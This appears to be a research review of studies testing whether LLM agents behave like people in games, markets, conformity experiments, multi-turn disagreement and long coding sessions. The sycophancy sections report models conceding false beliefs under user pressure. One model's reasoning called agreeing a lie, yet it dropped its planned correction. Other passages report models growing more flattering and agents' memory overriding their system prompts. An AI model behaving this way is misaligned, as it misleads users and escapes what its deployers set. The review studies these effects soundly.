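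The harness affected the result. All the agents received the full list of past prices and their own past forecasts, but the researchers varied how many of its own earlier explanations each agent saw. GPT-4 settled at a stable price when it saw three or more explanations, but not when it saw only one. An experimenter who changed that setting might conclude that the model had become less human, although the model and its instructions were the same.

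Similar price curves in human and simulated markets can also have different causes. In one simulated bubble, growth stopped when a GPT-3.5 agent lowered its forecast while still writing that it expected the price to rise further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to random noise in the model's output.

#### Players who do not learn from the group

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models resembled people in aggregate. In one study, ChatGPT-4 reproduced the range of human choices in games of trust, fairness and cooperation. Models have also matched the answers of demographic groups and reproduced several classic results in economics. Teo contrasts these results with studies in which more capable models played more uniformly than people do, and closer to a game's mathematical solution.

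In one of Teo's two games, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose 33. Someone who expects others to reason that way should choose 22, and further steps lead towards 0, the game's solution. The number of steps is the player's *level*, the k in "level-k". People differ in how far they reason, and their average choice is about 37. In a study that Teo cites, leading models chose about 18.

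Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's choices clustered around one or two numbers. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes output more random, spread the choices more widely around the same point but didn't create players who reasoned to different depths. Mixing models and settings worked better, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. However, a mixture can match the human spread without containing the same kinds of player.

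The other game ran for ten rounds and did test change over time. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and can put some into a shared fund. Each token in the fund gives every player 0.4 tokens, so the group gains from contributions but each contributor loses. People typically begin by giving about half and then give less, and their contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. If the largest model started at the human level, its contribution would be more than 9 tokens too high by the last round. A model whose behaviour barely changes can therefore become less realistic with every round as people's contributions fall.

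Teo concludes that the models choose a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and do not revise it as the game unfolds. The argument rests partly on the largest model's answers when asked what it would give if others gave various amounts. Its answers rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the others, about as much as cooperative people's do. Teo's view is that the model has this human reaction but does not use it during play.

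That does not follow from the strength of the reaction alone. A player who gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average reacts to any change in that average, but will keep giving 10 tokens as long as the average stays at 10.

The final round is better evidence, because contributing can no longer encourage others. People give somewhat less in that round, but the largest model gave its usual amount at four of the five temperatures tested, even when the prompt identified the round as the last. Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark do stop cooperating at the end, so this failure may be limited to smaller or older models.

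### Do larger models simulate people better?

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) asked in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* whether bigger models will close these gaps. They used 85 small models with the same design and source of training data but different sizes and amounts of training compute, then added 35 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. The behavioural task was to predict a person's next choice in a psychological experiment from that person's earlier choices and rewards.

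Predictions improved steadily with training compute, which explained 97 per cent of the differences in prediction error between the small models, but the gains varied across experiments. In one game of repeated choices, Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy from 72 to 90 per cent would take about 40 times more compute. For at least a third of the behavioural tasks, they don't expect scale alone to help much.

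Several of the difficult tasks involve risk, or related rewards where the result for one option gives information about others. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on the human data for five of the weakest tasks, but larger models did significantly better on only one. Performance may be limited partly by the human data, since the same person's measured attitude to risk can change between sessions.

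This is compatible with the studies in which capable models moved away from human play. Those studies mostly let chat models choose for themselves, and they may look for the best move. Ziems and colleagues asked *base models*, which are pre-trained but not post-trained as assistants, to predict what somebody else did. They chose base models because other research had found that post-training makes answers more uniform. In Teo's experiment, though, post-training made no detectable difference to the spread of first-round contributions.

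Errors are also less likely to build up when a model predicts a person's choices than when it plays the game itself. Before each prediction, the model sees what the person really did, including any choice it predicted wrongly. In a simulation, it sees its own earlier choices instead, so an early mistake becomes part of the history on which it bases its next choice.

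## Experiments on social pressure and group influence

In the foraging game, an agent that moved towards a bolder partner also earned more, so it could have compromised out of self-interest. Most experiments on social pressure remove that motive by keeping the payoffs the same whatever the others say.

### Four kinds of social influence

Suppose an agent playing a cautious buyer turns down a used camera because the seller has no reviews, but ten messages later writes that the camera sounds great. Someone may have pointed out that the payment is refundable. That is a good reason to reconsider and would sway a cautious person too, so the change would not be a failure of the persona. Alternatively, three other agents may have voted to buy, or the user may have sounded hurt by the refusal. The agent may also have picked up a chatty partner's tone without intending to place the order. The transcripts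 could look almost identical in all of these cases.

| Kind of influence | What it predicts | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by a reason | Good arguments work better than bad ones, and the new view lasts after the speaker has gone | Vary the argument and keep the speaker the same, then ask again in private |
| Giving way to a majority | The number and unity of the others matter, even if they give no reasons | Vary how many peers agree and whether one dissents |
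| Agreeing to please (*sycophancy*) | The reply follows what the user wants, while a private answer stays the same | Attribute the same claim to the user or to a third party |
| Copying a partner's manner | Tone and vocabulary change, but choices need not | Score manner and position separately, and change the partner |

When seven people give the same answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right, and anyone who is unsure should take it into account. Psychologists therefore distinguish *informational influence*, where people use others' answers to find the truth, from *normative influence*, where they go along to fit in.

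### Following a majority

There are good data on how people respond to majority pressure. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same clearly wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer in about 32 per cent of these trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure dropped to about 5.5 per cent. In 1990 Dominic Abrams and colleagues found that conformity also depended on whether the majority belonged to the participant's own group.

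*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted both experiments for 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone and then saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. The nine tasks included a text version of the line test, science questions and logic puzzles. A model counted as conforming only if it switched from its own answer to the peers' answer. The group labels were arbitrary (Group Blue and Group Green), distinguished AI systems from humans, or indicated the peers' model family.

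| Source of the wrong answer | People | Models, answering at once | Models, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority without group labels | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Majority from own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Majority from another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Group labels affected models that answered immediately in the same direction as they affected people, but a majority from the model's own group had a much weaker effect than it had on people. Absolute conformity rates are harder to compare because the people judged lines, while the models' rates are averages over nine tasks of varying difficulty. Without labels, one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, conformed in 40.8 per cent of trials, while none of the others exceeded 16.9 per cent.

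Models told that they were Blue followed a Green majority in only 4.2 per cent of trials. Persuasion cannot explain this effect of the colours, because the wrong answer stayed the same and belonging to Group Green is no evidence of a peer's competence. The effect of an ally differed even more from human behaviour. When a majority from the model's own group gave the wrong answer and one peer from the other group gave the right one, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. A correct ally from the model's own group made almost no difference (16.4 per cent).

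Instructing the models to reason before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority and made most of the group effects too small to detect. But a model that ignored everyone would score perfectly on a test in which the majority is always wrong, so a test of sensible judgement also needs trials in which the majority is right. Soffer and colleagues cite another study in which reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct majority.

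A conformity experiment also needs repetition. If a model chooses answer A in 60 per cent of runs when it is alone, one switch to B after hearing from its peers could be chance. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore asked a model the same question many times and compared the distribution of answers with and without an invented consensus. Frontier models conformed in this test too. Both experiments measure how strongly a model reacts at one moment, so an unrealistic result is an error in the strength of that reaction. Finding drift requires following the same agent over many steps.

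### Waiting in public and in private

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested agents with a version of the marshmallow test. In the original test, preschool children could eat one treat now or wait for two. In this version, an agent either ate its marshmallow, which ended the run, or waited at each of 20 steps. Agents that waited at every step received two marshmallows.

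The researchers varied the persona's age (child, adult, senior or none) and appetite (craving, liking, neutral or none). Some agents had to use a tool for asking themselves questions, while for others it was optional. Agents were either alone or in a room where they saw what their peers did. The researchers ran the 64 resulting combinations with eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of 84,540 runs.

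#### How to read a survival curve

A *survival curve* plots the share of agents still waiting after each step. In an invented example with 100 agents, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Waiting before the step | Eat at this step | Risk at this step | Still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 10% | 72% |
| 3 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54% |

If n_i agents are still waiting before step i and d_i of them eat, the share left after step t is:

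S(t) = (1 − d_1/n_1) · (1 − d_2/n_2) · … · (1 − d_t/n_t)

The curve can only fall or stay level, so a fall is not evidence of drift. If agents had a constant 1 per cent chance of eating at each step, about 18 per cent would have eaten by step 20, even though they followed the same rule throughout. Evidence of drift has to come from the risk column. In the example, the increase from 10 to 25 per cent suggests that the remaining agents became less patient. The earlier decrease from 20 to 10 per cent has a simpler explanation, which is that the least patient agents had already left.

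On average, 82.4 per cent of agents waited to the end. About 6 per cent ate at the first opportunity, and the risk of eating was low after that. This looks more like a mismatch present from the start than like drift. However, the risk rose again between steps 14 and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. An agent that has waited for 17 steps has only a few left before its reward doubles, so giving up then makes less sense than giving up at once.

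#### The effect of company

Being in a room with others made almost no difference to whether agents waited. On average, 82.7 per cent waited to the end in public and 82.2 per cent in private. At any given step, the odds of eating in private were 0.99 times the odds in public, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.514).

Being in public barely changed the agents' choices, but it did change their explanations. Of those that ate, 5.0 per cent in public cited their peers' behaviour, compared with none in private. Agents in private more often cited tiredness or the long wait (13.4 per cent, against 7.7 per cent in public). A study that coded only the explanations would have overstated the social effect on behaviour.

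In the public condition, however, agents could both be seen by their peers and see them. Patient peers might encourage an agent to wait and impatient ones might tempt it to eat, and these effects could cancel out in the average. Agents that saw more of their peers eat were more likely to eat, but this could also have happened because agents in the same room are not statistically independent.

#### The effect of the persona

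Personas had much larger effects. The odds of eating at a given step were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 5.60 times as high for a senior. If an adult had a 0.5 per cent chance of eating at each step, a child's chance would be about 4.2 per cent. After 20 steps, 90 per cent of the adults would still be waiting, but only 43 per cent of the children. Agents playing children mostly attributed their choice to impulse or craving, while those playing seniors mostly said they had weighed costs and benefits. Without personas, nearly every agent waited.

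Bogdanov and colleagues warn against reading these figures as facts about real age groups. They did not test people, and the children in the original marshmallow test faced real sweets. Requiring agents to question themselves slightly raised the odds of eating, by a factor of 1.10.

### Repeated pressure from one user

Peers in a majority experiment only state their answers, whereas a user who objects is addressing the model directly, and developers train models to satisfy users. Researchers often call any change of answer under such pressure sycophancy, but a model may also change its answer because it was unsure to begin with.

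Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured a model's uncertainty before applying pressure. They put each multiple-choice question to an open-weight model 100 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, H, much as *THEATRON* measured the variety of an agent's trades. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer. In a separate conversation, the model chose from four options, and the user then suggested a fifth, which was always wrong.

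Seven models gave way to social pressure in 10 to 29 per cent of cases when they were certain of their answers (H = 0), depending on the subject, and in 30 to 40 per cent when they were less certain (H above 0). The gap was much wider for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, where it gave way in 7.0 per cent of cases when certain and 77.2 per cent when uncertain. GPT-5.4 gave way on 13.9 per cent of business questions when certain and 29.9 per cent when uncertain.

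Guo and colleagues go slightly beyond their data when they call giving way at zero entropy "pure sycophancy". A model that gives the same answer 100 times can still be wrong, and it may treat a user's objection as evidence of an error. Models also yielded more often when the user seemed to be an expert, which would be reasonable if they were treating the suggestion as evidence. The entropy control is still valuable, because without it researchers would mistake ordinary doubt for sycophancy.

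#### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A language model played a user who was sure of a false belief, read each reply and wrote a new one-sentence objection. A run ended when the model under test stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The table gives the results for 100 questions containing a false assumption. The last two columns are calculated from the published totals and can be read like the risk column of a survival table.

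| Model | Gave way by turn 5 | Gave way by turn 25 | Risk in turns 6–10 | Risk in turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 27% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 34% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 52% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 86% | 0% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and their cumulative totals support this. The totals do not show that resistance weakens over time, because they cannot fall even when the risk of conceding does. For all four models, that risk was lower in turns 21 to 25 than in turns 6 to 10, although by then only three of Gemini's conversations were still going. The most likely explanation is that models concede more readily on some questions than on others, and those conversations end first. Gemini's risk did rise sharply after the first five turns, so pressure may build up early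 in a conversation.

Models resisted more when the false belief was a stereotype about a group of people. On these stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave in by turn 25 in about a fifth of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge throughout, and a human annotator agreed with 88 per cent of its verdicts in a sample of 100.

Some models' written reasoning can help show whether they conceded to please the user or because they were persuaded. In 50 to 89 per cent of the concessions analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct position. For instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro had explained that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, not their weight, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user that they use weight sensors. In its reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Written reasoning is not a reliable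 record of how a model reaches its output, but a model that had been persuaded would be unlikely to write this.

The user in these conversations was never right, so a stubborn model would have scored well. According to *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark, one older test counted every changed answer as sycophancy, including justified corrections, and another could penalise appropriate warmth. *FIGS* uses more natural conversations and scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy. That separation is essential for an assigned persona, because a gentle counsellor should sound sympathetic to a client's mistaken belief without adopting it, while a timid trainee or a shopkeeper whose staff keep bargaining might really give in. None of these studies had people defend a fact through 25 rounds of objections, so there is no human rate to aim for.

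### Whether conversations follow from stated views

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents behave consistently with what they report about themselves. Each agent received an American demographic profile and rated its agreement, from 1 to 5, with a statement such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" or "Taxes help to meet the needs of society". It then answered nine yes–no questions about its openness to persuasion, such as whether it often had second thoughts after hearing another opinion. Finally, the agents discussed the statement in pairs, and a judge model rated each pair's agreement from 1 to 5.

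If the agents' answers described them accurately, the researchers could produce agreement or disagreement by choosing which agents to pair. They ran six tests of this idea on seven models: Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B), Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Olmo 7B.

| Expected result | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Agreement falls as stated preferences move apart | All models passed |
| Opposed pairs disagree as strongly as like-minded pairs agree | All failed |
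| Pairs who share a strong dislike agree more than pairs with differing views | All failed |
| The topic makes no difference once preferences are the same | Most failed |
| Agreement rises with openness | All passed |
| Among completely opposed pairs, two closed-minded agents agree least | Most failed |

The tests that every model passed measured broad trends and did not show how rarely the agents disagreed. In the detailed analysis of Qwen2.5 7B, pairs with opposite preferences still averaged about 3.6 out of 5 for agreement, and fewer than 1 per cent of all conversations scored below 3. Giving the agents a slant, such as telling them they were liberal Democrats before they discussed immigration, did not remove the effect.

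Persuasion is an unlikely explanation for this. If agents were convincing each other, openness should matter most when they start far apart. Yet among completely opposed pairs, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness produced more agreement than two closed-minded agents did. Sycophancy or general politeness is a better explanation. The researchers analysed only the agreement score at the end of each conversation. They could have checked whether either agent had changed its mind by asking both for their preferences again in private.

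Some of the failures depend on debatable expectations. Mooney and colleagues predicted an average of 1.8 for opposed pairs by inverting the scores of like-minded pairs. People discussing soft drinks with a stranger may also be more willing to agree warmly than to contradict each other flatly, but the study included no human pairs for comparison. It is stranger that agents who shared a dislike agreed less than agents who shared an enthusiasm, since both agents in each pair held the same view. Part of that difference could come from the judge mistaking negative language for disagreement. All the models were small by current standards.

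### Copying a partner's manner

Researchers can tell whether a model has copied its partner only if they know how it would have talked without that partner's influence. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping used conversations between two copies of the same model as the baseline. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first with a copy and then with a different model, with one side in favour and the other against.

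When copies of a model debated each other, they ended up writing in a recognisable style specific to that model, whatever the topic. Repeated runs ended in a similar style, and so did discussions in which neither side had a role to defend. Ko and Geiping call these end states *attractors*, after the states in which a physical system tends to settle.

They then measured how much closer two different models ended up when they debated each other. They used embeddings of the final replies, as Luo and Laban did for their drift score, and compared the distances between them:

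C = 1 − ‖m_A − m_B‖ / ‖s_A − s_B‖

Here m_A and m_B are the final replies when models A and B debate each other, and s_A and s_B are their final replies when each debates a copy of itself. C is 0 if m_A and m_B are as far apart as s_A and s_B, and 1 if there is no distance between m_A and m_B. C averaged 23.6 per cent over 17 pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68.0 per cent of the distance, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart.

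The influence was often one-sided. On a scale from 0 (the model stayed at its own usual end point) to 1 (it reached its partner's), GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. All the models also moved far in directions unrelated to their partner's style, so a conversation between two models is more than a blend of their habits.

A judge model's ratings suggest what models picked up from their conversation partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more with it than with copies of themselves. Models that debated Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

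Manner and opinion did not always change together. After every turn, each model filled in a short questionnaire about its stance. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whether their role was to support or oppose the statement, partly losing the position the prompt had assigned. Grok's replies grew more like its opponent's, but its stance stayed extreme. A drift score based on text similarity would have treated both cases as the same kind of change.

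### When communication makes behaviour steadier

Social contact can also make behaviour more regular. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play four games for ten rounds. In each round, both players chose A or B. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by letting the other down, to Harmony, in which cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does. In half the runs, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice. Economists call such non-binding messages *cheap talk*.

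Without messages, agents changed their action in an average of 63.8 per cent of rounds after the first. Messages reduced this share to 18.9 per cent. Of 96 combinations of model, game and background story, 71 became significantly steadier and five became less steady. All five involved stories about social life or teams.

The average depends heavily on two of the four models. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action in 94.4 per cent of rounds and Granite 3.3 8B in 91.7 per cent. Choosing at random would produce a change in only half of rounds, so these models were alternating between A and B. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma 2 9B and 8 in Falcon 3 7B.

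An agent that alternates between actions in every round has the highest possible switching score, but it is following a fixed rule. The messages therefore replaced one regular pattern with another rather than correcting a gradual drift. Under the new pattern, agents chose the cooperative action more often and stayed with it. For an agent meant to be a dependable partner, this would remove a level error, meaning that the agent had cooperated too little throughout.

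Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered by taking decisions from finished games and recalculating the probability of each action with a different message in the prompt. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Unrelated text reduced it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 points when the text looked like a message from the partner. Qwen therefore responded to what its partner had written. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced switching by 4.8 points and the real message by 4.4, so its small gain in steadiness may have had nothing to do with communication.

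### Persona and memory in a society of fifty agents

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 agents that could choose whom to interact with, unlike agents in two-player experiments, whose partners are fixed. The agents all ran on Qwen3.5-122B, and each had its own persona and a memory that it wrote itself. They had no task, and could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, because the result of a single run could be a fluke.

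In every world, agents had contact with many others early on, then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Some pairs formed in several worlds, more often than chance or the sociability of the individual agents could explain. Similar personalities did not make a lasting pair more likely, but what two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact had a modest effect. Two agents whose emotional tone was similar and unusually strong in those hours were 1.24 times as likely as average to become a lasting pair.

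The researchers compared the networks with contacts that sensors had recorded between people at a conference. Several features matched, but the lasting ties were structured differently. The comparison is loose because agents who chat without a purpose have different reasons to stay in touch than people at a conference.

#### Swapping the persona and the memory

In a separate world, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to 50 milder ones. At regular checkpoints they copied every agent and gave personality tests to the copies, so the testing did not disturb the running world. The authoritarian agent scored very differently from the others at every checkpoint, even after hours of contact with them.

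The researchers then made two hybrids by swapping the memories of an ordinary agent and the authoritarian agent while each kept its own persona. Both hybrids scored between the two originals. Across 20 such pairings, swapping either the memory or the persona moved the recipient about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor, and swapping the memory moved it slightly further (p = 0.02).

The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must overlap. One reason is that the authoritarian agent chose what to record in its memory and wrote it in its own words, so an agent that receives the memory also receives some of the persona. Rewriting the memory in neutral language, with the same events, would help to separate the effect of experience from the effect of style.

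The researchers also restarted a world after swapping two agents' memories and conversation histories. From its next turn, each agent behaved like the one whose past it had received, despite its own persona prompt. The personal agent "Paul" had likewise stayed in character for a while from its history alone. A deployed agent's memory file can thus influence its behaviour in ways that conflict with the system prompt. It is uncertain how far this generalises, because all 20 pairings used the same authoritarian donor, world and model.

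### Agents that rewrite their own identity

In most experiments the persona text is fixed, and only behaviour can drift from it. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let agents edit the text. Its 25 agents all used Claude Haiku 4.5. They lived on a grid with scarce water and died if they ran out of it. Their personas ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent had a permanent original profile and an editable current one, which listed its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. When an agent had collected enough important memories, the software showed it both profiles and prompted it to say whether it had changed.

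In nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One agent vowed not to present its inaction as strategy. Another, named Hale, revised its identity five times in one run without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception.

Hardship did not visibly push the agents towards cruelty, but the experiment was badly placed to detect it. In the set of runs that the researchers report in detail, nine of 25 agents changed their profile when water was easiest to keep, and four when it was scarcer. Almost all the agents died, and dead agents cannot revise anything. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much an agent had to remember before it could reflect:

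| Threshold for reflection | Agents that revised their identity | Average step of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

An experimenter can therefore make identities look more or less stable by changing one setting in the harness. The experiment had only one run at each threshold and eight revisions in all, so it provides little evidence about the direction of the changes.

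A few ruthless agents adopted rules that protected others. The default assistant's traits may have re-emerged, as they did when fictional characters faded in long dialogues. The change may equally have been a response to the prompt, since a model given two versions of a profile and a question about change is strongly cued to write a story of moral growth. Ng and colleagues did not run agents without a persona, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. They also did not establish whether agents acted differently after a revision. The memory swaps by Alisch and colleagues suggest that an agent's own writing can alter its behaviour, but a revised profile is still only a self-description, and the ADHD experiments showed that self-descriptions can differ greatly from behaviour.

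## Records of agents in real use

Researchers built every situation described so far. This section covers agents in ordinary use, whose histories run to thousands of steps, whose harnesses restart them, and whose customers haggle. Records of these agents can reveal problems that no experimenter thought to look for, but they usually lack a comparison, because nobody ran the same agent with a different history. Researchers can sometimes supply the comparison afterwards by changing one thing in a copy of the record.

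### How ContextEcho tests a copied session

Ding and colleagues used 57 sessions that 29 people had donated from their own work. The agents ran in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two programming harnesses. Most sessions concerned software, but eight were research or writing projects. An agent may take many *agent steps*, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, between two messages from its user. The session they used to compare models had 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps.

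To see how a model behaves at step 4,794, for example, the researchers copy the record up to that step, then add a one-sentence request to set the coding task aside and one short question. They score the reply and discard the copy, so no question can influence a later one. Because the record is text, they can give it to any model, including one that had no part in the session.

A change in the reply could simply be the effect of a long context. Ding and colleagues therefore ask the same question after a *control history*, a context of matched length without the content under study. Theirs is meaningless filler in the style of "lorem ipsum", with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real record. The *drift gap* is the difference between the two scores:

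Δ(t, M) = (1/|P|) · Σ [J_filler(p) − J_real(p)]

M is the model, t is the step at which the researchers cut the record, and P is the set of questions. J_filler(p) and J_real(p) are the average scores of the replies to question p after the filler and after the real session. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores a reply 3 if it sounds like a cautious assistant ("I don't have preferences") and 0 if it commits to a personal preference without hedging. Its input does not show which history came before the reply.

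Suppose a model's replies to five questions score 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 after the filler, and 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2 after the real session. The averages are 2.4 and 1.6, so the gap is 0.8. A single gap compares the two histories at only one step, so the researchers need gaps from several steps of the same session to measure change over time.

### What changed in the 23 models

The main results come from five questions about programming and the model itself, such as whether it ever tires of helping with bugs. Ding and colleagues put them to 22 models at 12 points of the long session, and to one more model at a single point. As mentioned earlier, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23. These six models show the range:

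| Model | After filler | After real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap between scores after the real session and after the filler is close to zero for both Llama 3.3 and Claude Opus 4.1, but for opposite reasons. Llama 3.3 hedged after both. Opus 4.1 already stated preferences freely after the filler, so the real session could change little. Either Opus 4.1 has a level error, or the scale describes default assistant behaviour that Opus 4.1 never had. The gap also can't be used to rank models by caution. GPT-4o still scored far higher after the real session than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did after the filler.

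The shift affected some subjects much more than others. In six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user, such as whether the two were friends, but only 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?" For factual questions, such as the capital of France, the gap was exactly zero in 21 of the 22 models tested. The models still identified themselves correctly and answered factual questions as before, but they described themselves more like a person with tastes and experiences.

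The agent in the recorded session was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so nearly all the models tested were continuing another model's session. GPT-4o, for example, continued a history full of Claude's phrasing. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison measures how far one model's manner carries over to another that continues its transcript. How far most of these models would drift over their own histories remains untested. The same limitation applies to the trading agents that took over a drifted run.

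#### Costs to the user

One test asked for a single command with no introduction and no formatting, and a program checked the replies. Across three sessions, the share of replies that passed was 53 percentage points lower after the real history than after the filler for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 17.5 points lower for Opus 4.1. In the main session, Opus 4.1's typical reply was nearly eight times as long after the real history as after the filler, and Haiku's was a little over twice as long. Opus 4.1 had no drift gap and Haiku had one of the largest, so the change that the judge measured cannot by itself explain the extra length. When the request fixed the output exactly, for example to one word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied equally well after the real history and after the filler.

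The evidence for the improvement in tool calls mentioned earlier depends on how failed calls are treated. Ding and colleagues compared calls only where the model produced a usable one after both histories. When they counted missing and malformed calls as failures, the improvement remained statistically significant for only one of three models. Single runs can also be misleading. In a test on new tasks, the model's first run of one task took 5.6 times as long per turn after the real session as without it, but over three runs the model was slightly faster after the session.

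### An early shift that does not build up

If long work slowly wore a persona down, the gap should widen with every hundred steps. Ding and colleagues looked for this in four Claude models at eight points up to step 1,500, with 25 replies per history at each point. The table shows the gaps at five of the points:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
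| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

For the three models that shifted, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.4, so most of the variation within a row means little. The difference between steps 5 and 25 for Sonnet 4.6 is larger. Most of the change in these models had happened within 25 steps, and in Sonnet 4.5 it had happened after one. The first stretch of real work seems to trigger the shift, rather than the shift building up gradually.

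A larger study covered all 57 sessions with one model, Claude Sonnet 5. The average gap was 0.165, and it was 0.041 larger in the first third of a session than in the last. The design may hide some growth because in most tests the model read a window of about 30,000 characters (roughly 5,000 words), so its context at step 8,800 was no longer than at much earlier steps. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with complete histories and again found almost no change from beginning to end (0.01). The uncertainty range was −0.17 to 0.18, so the gap could still have risen by as much as its average.

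#### Compaction

On average, the shift changed little after compaction, even though compaction removes much of the original session from the context. Across the 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, which is within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had set for "no meaningful effect".

The summary may not have preserved the shift. In the long session, the researchers took the second reading 100 steps after the compaction, and Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had needed no more than 25 steps to shift in the first place. The compaction could therefore have restored the default manner, and the models could have shifted again before the second reading. The outcome is much the same for a user, but a developer who wants to prevent the shift would need to know whether it persists through the compaction or returns afterwards.

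#### Other people's sessions

Any real agent work seems to cause the shift, regardless of what happened in the particular session. When Ding and colleagues replaced the real history with an unrelated session, or with the same session in shuffled order, the shift was almost the same size (the differences were 0.013 and 0.018, both within chance). However, Claude Code sessions shifted the same model about twice as far as Codex CLI sessions.

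Meaningless text also has an effect. The average gap was 0.20 when the comparison was a conversation filled with lorem ipsum, and 0.68 when it was a conversation with no earlier text. If the two figures come from comparable tests, filler alone lowered the score by 0.48, more than the further 0.20 from the real content. In a study that compared long sessions only with fresh chats, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the work.

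### Judges that disagree about the direction

Ding and colleagues had judges from five model families score the larger study, and the average gap depended on the judge. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the largest gap, 0.166. Scores from a GPT judge gave −0.116, which would mean that real work made Claude Sonnet 5 slightly *more* like a cautious assistant. The five judges' combined scores gave a gap of 0.037, about 1 per cent of the scale, and the average gap from the Claude and GPT judges was indistinguishable from zero.

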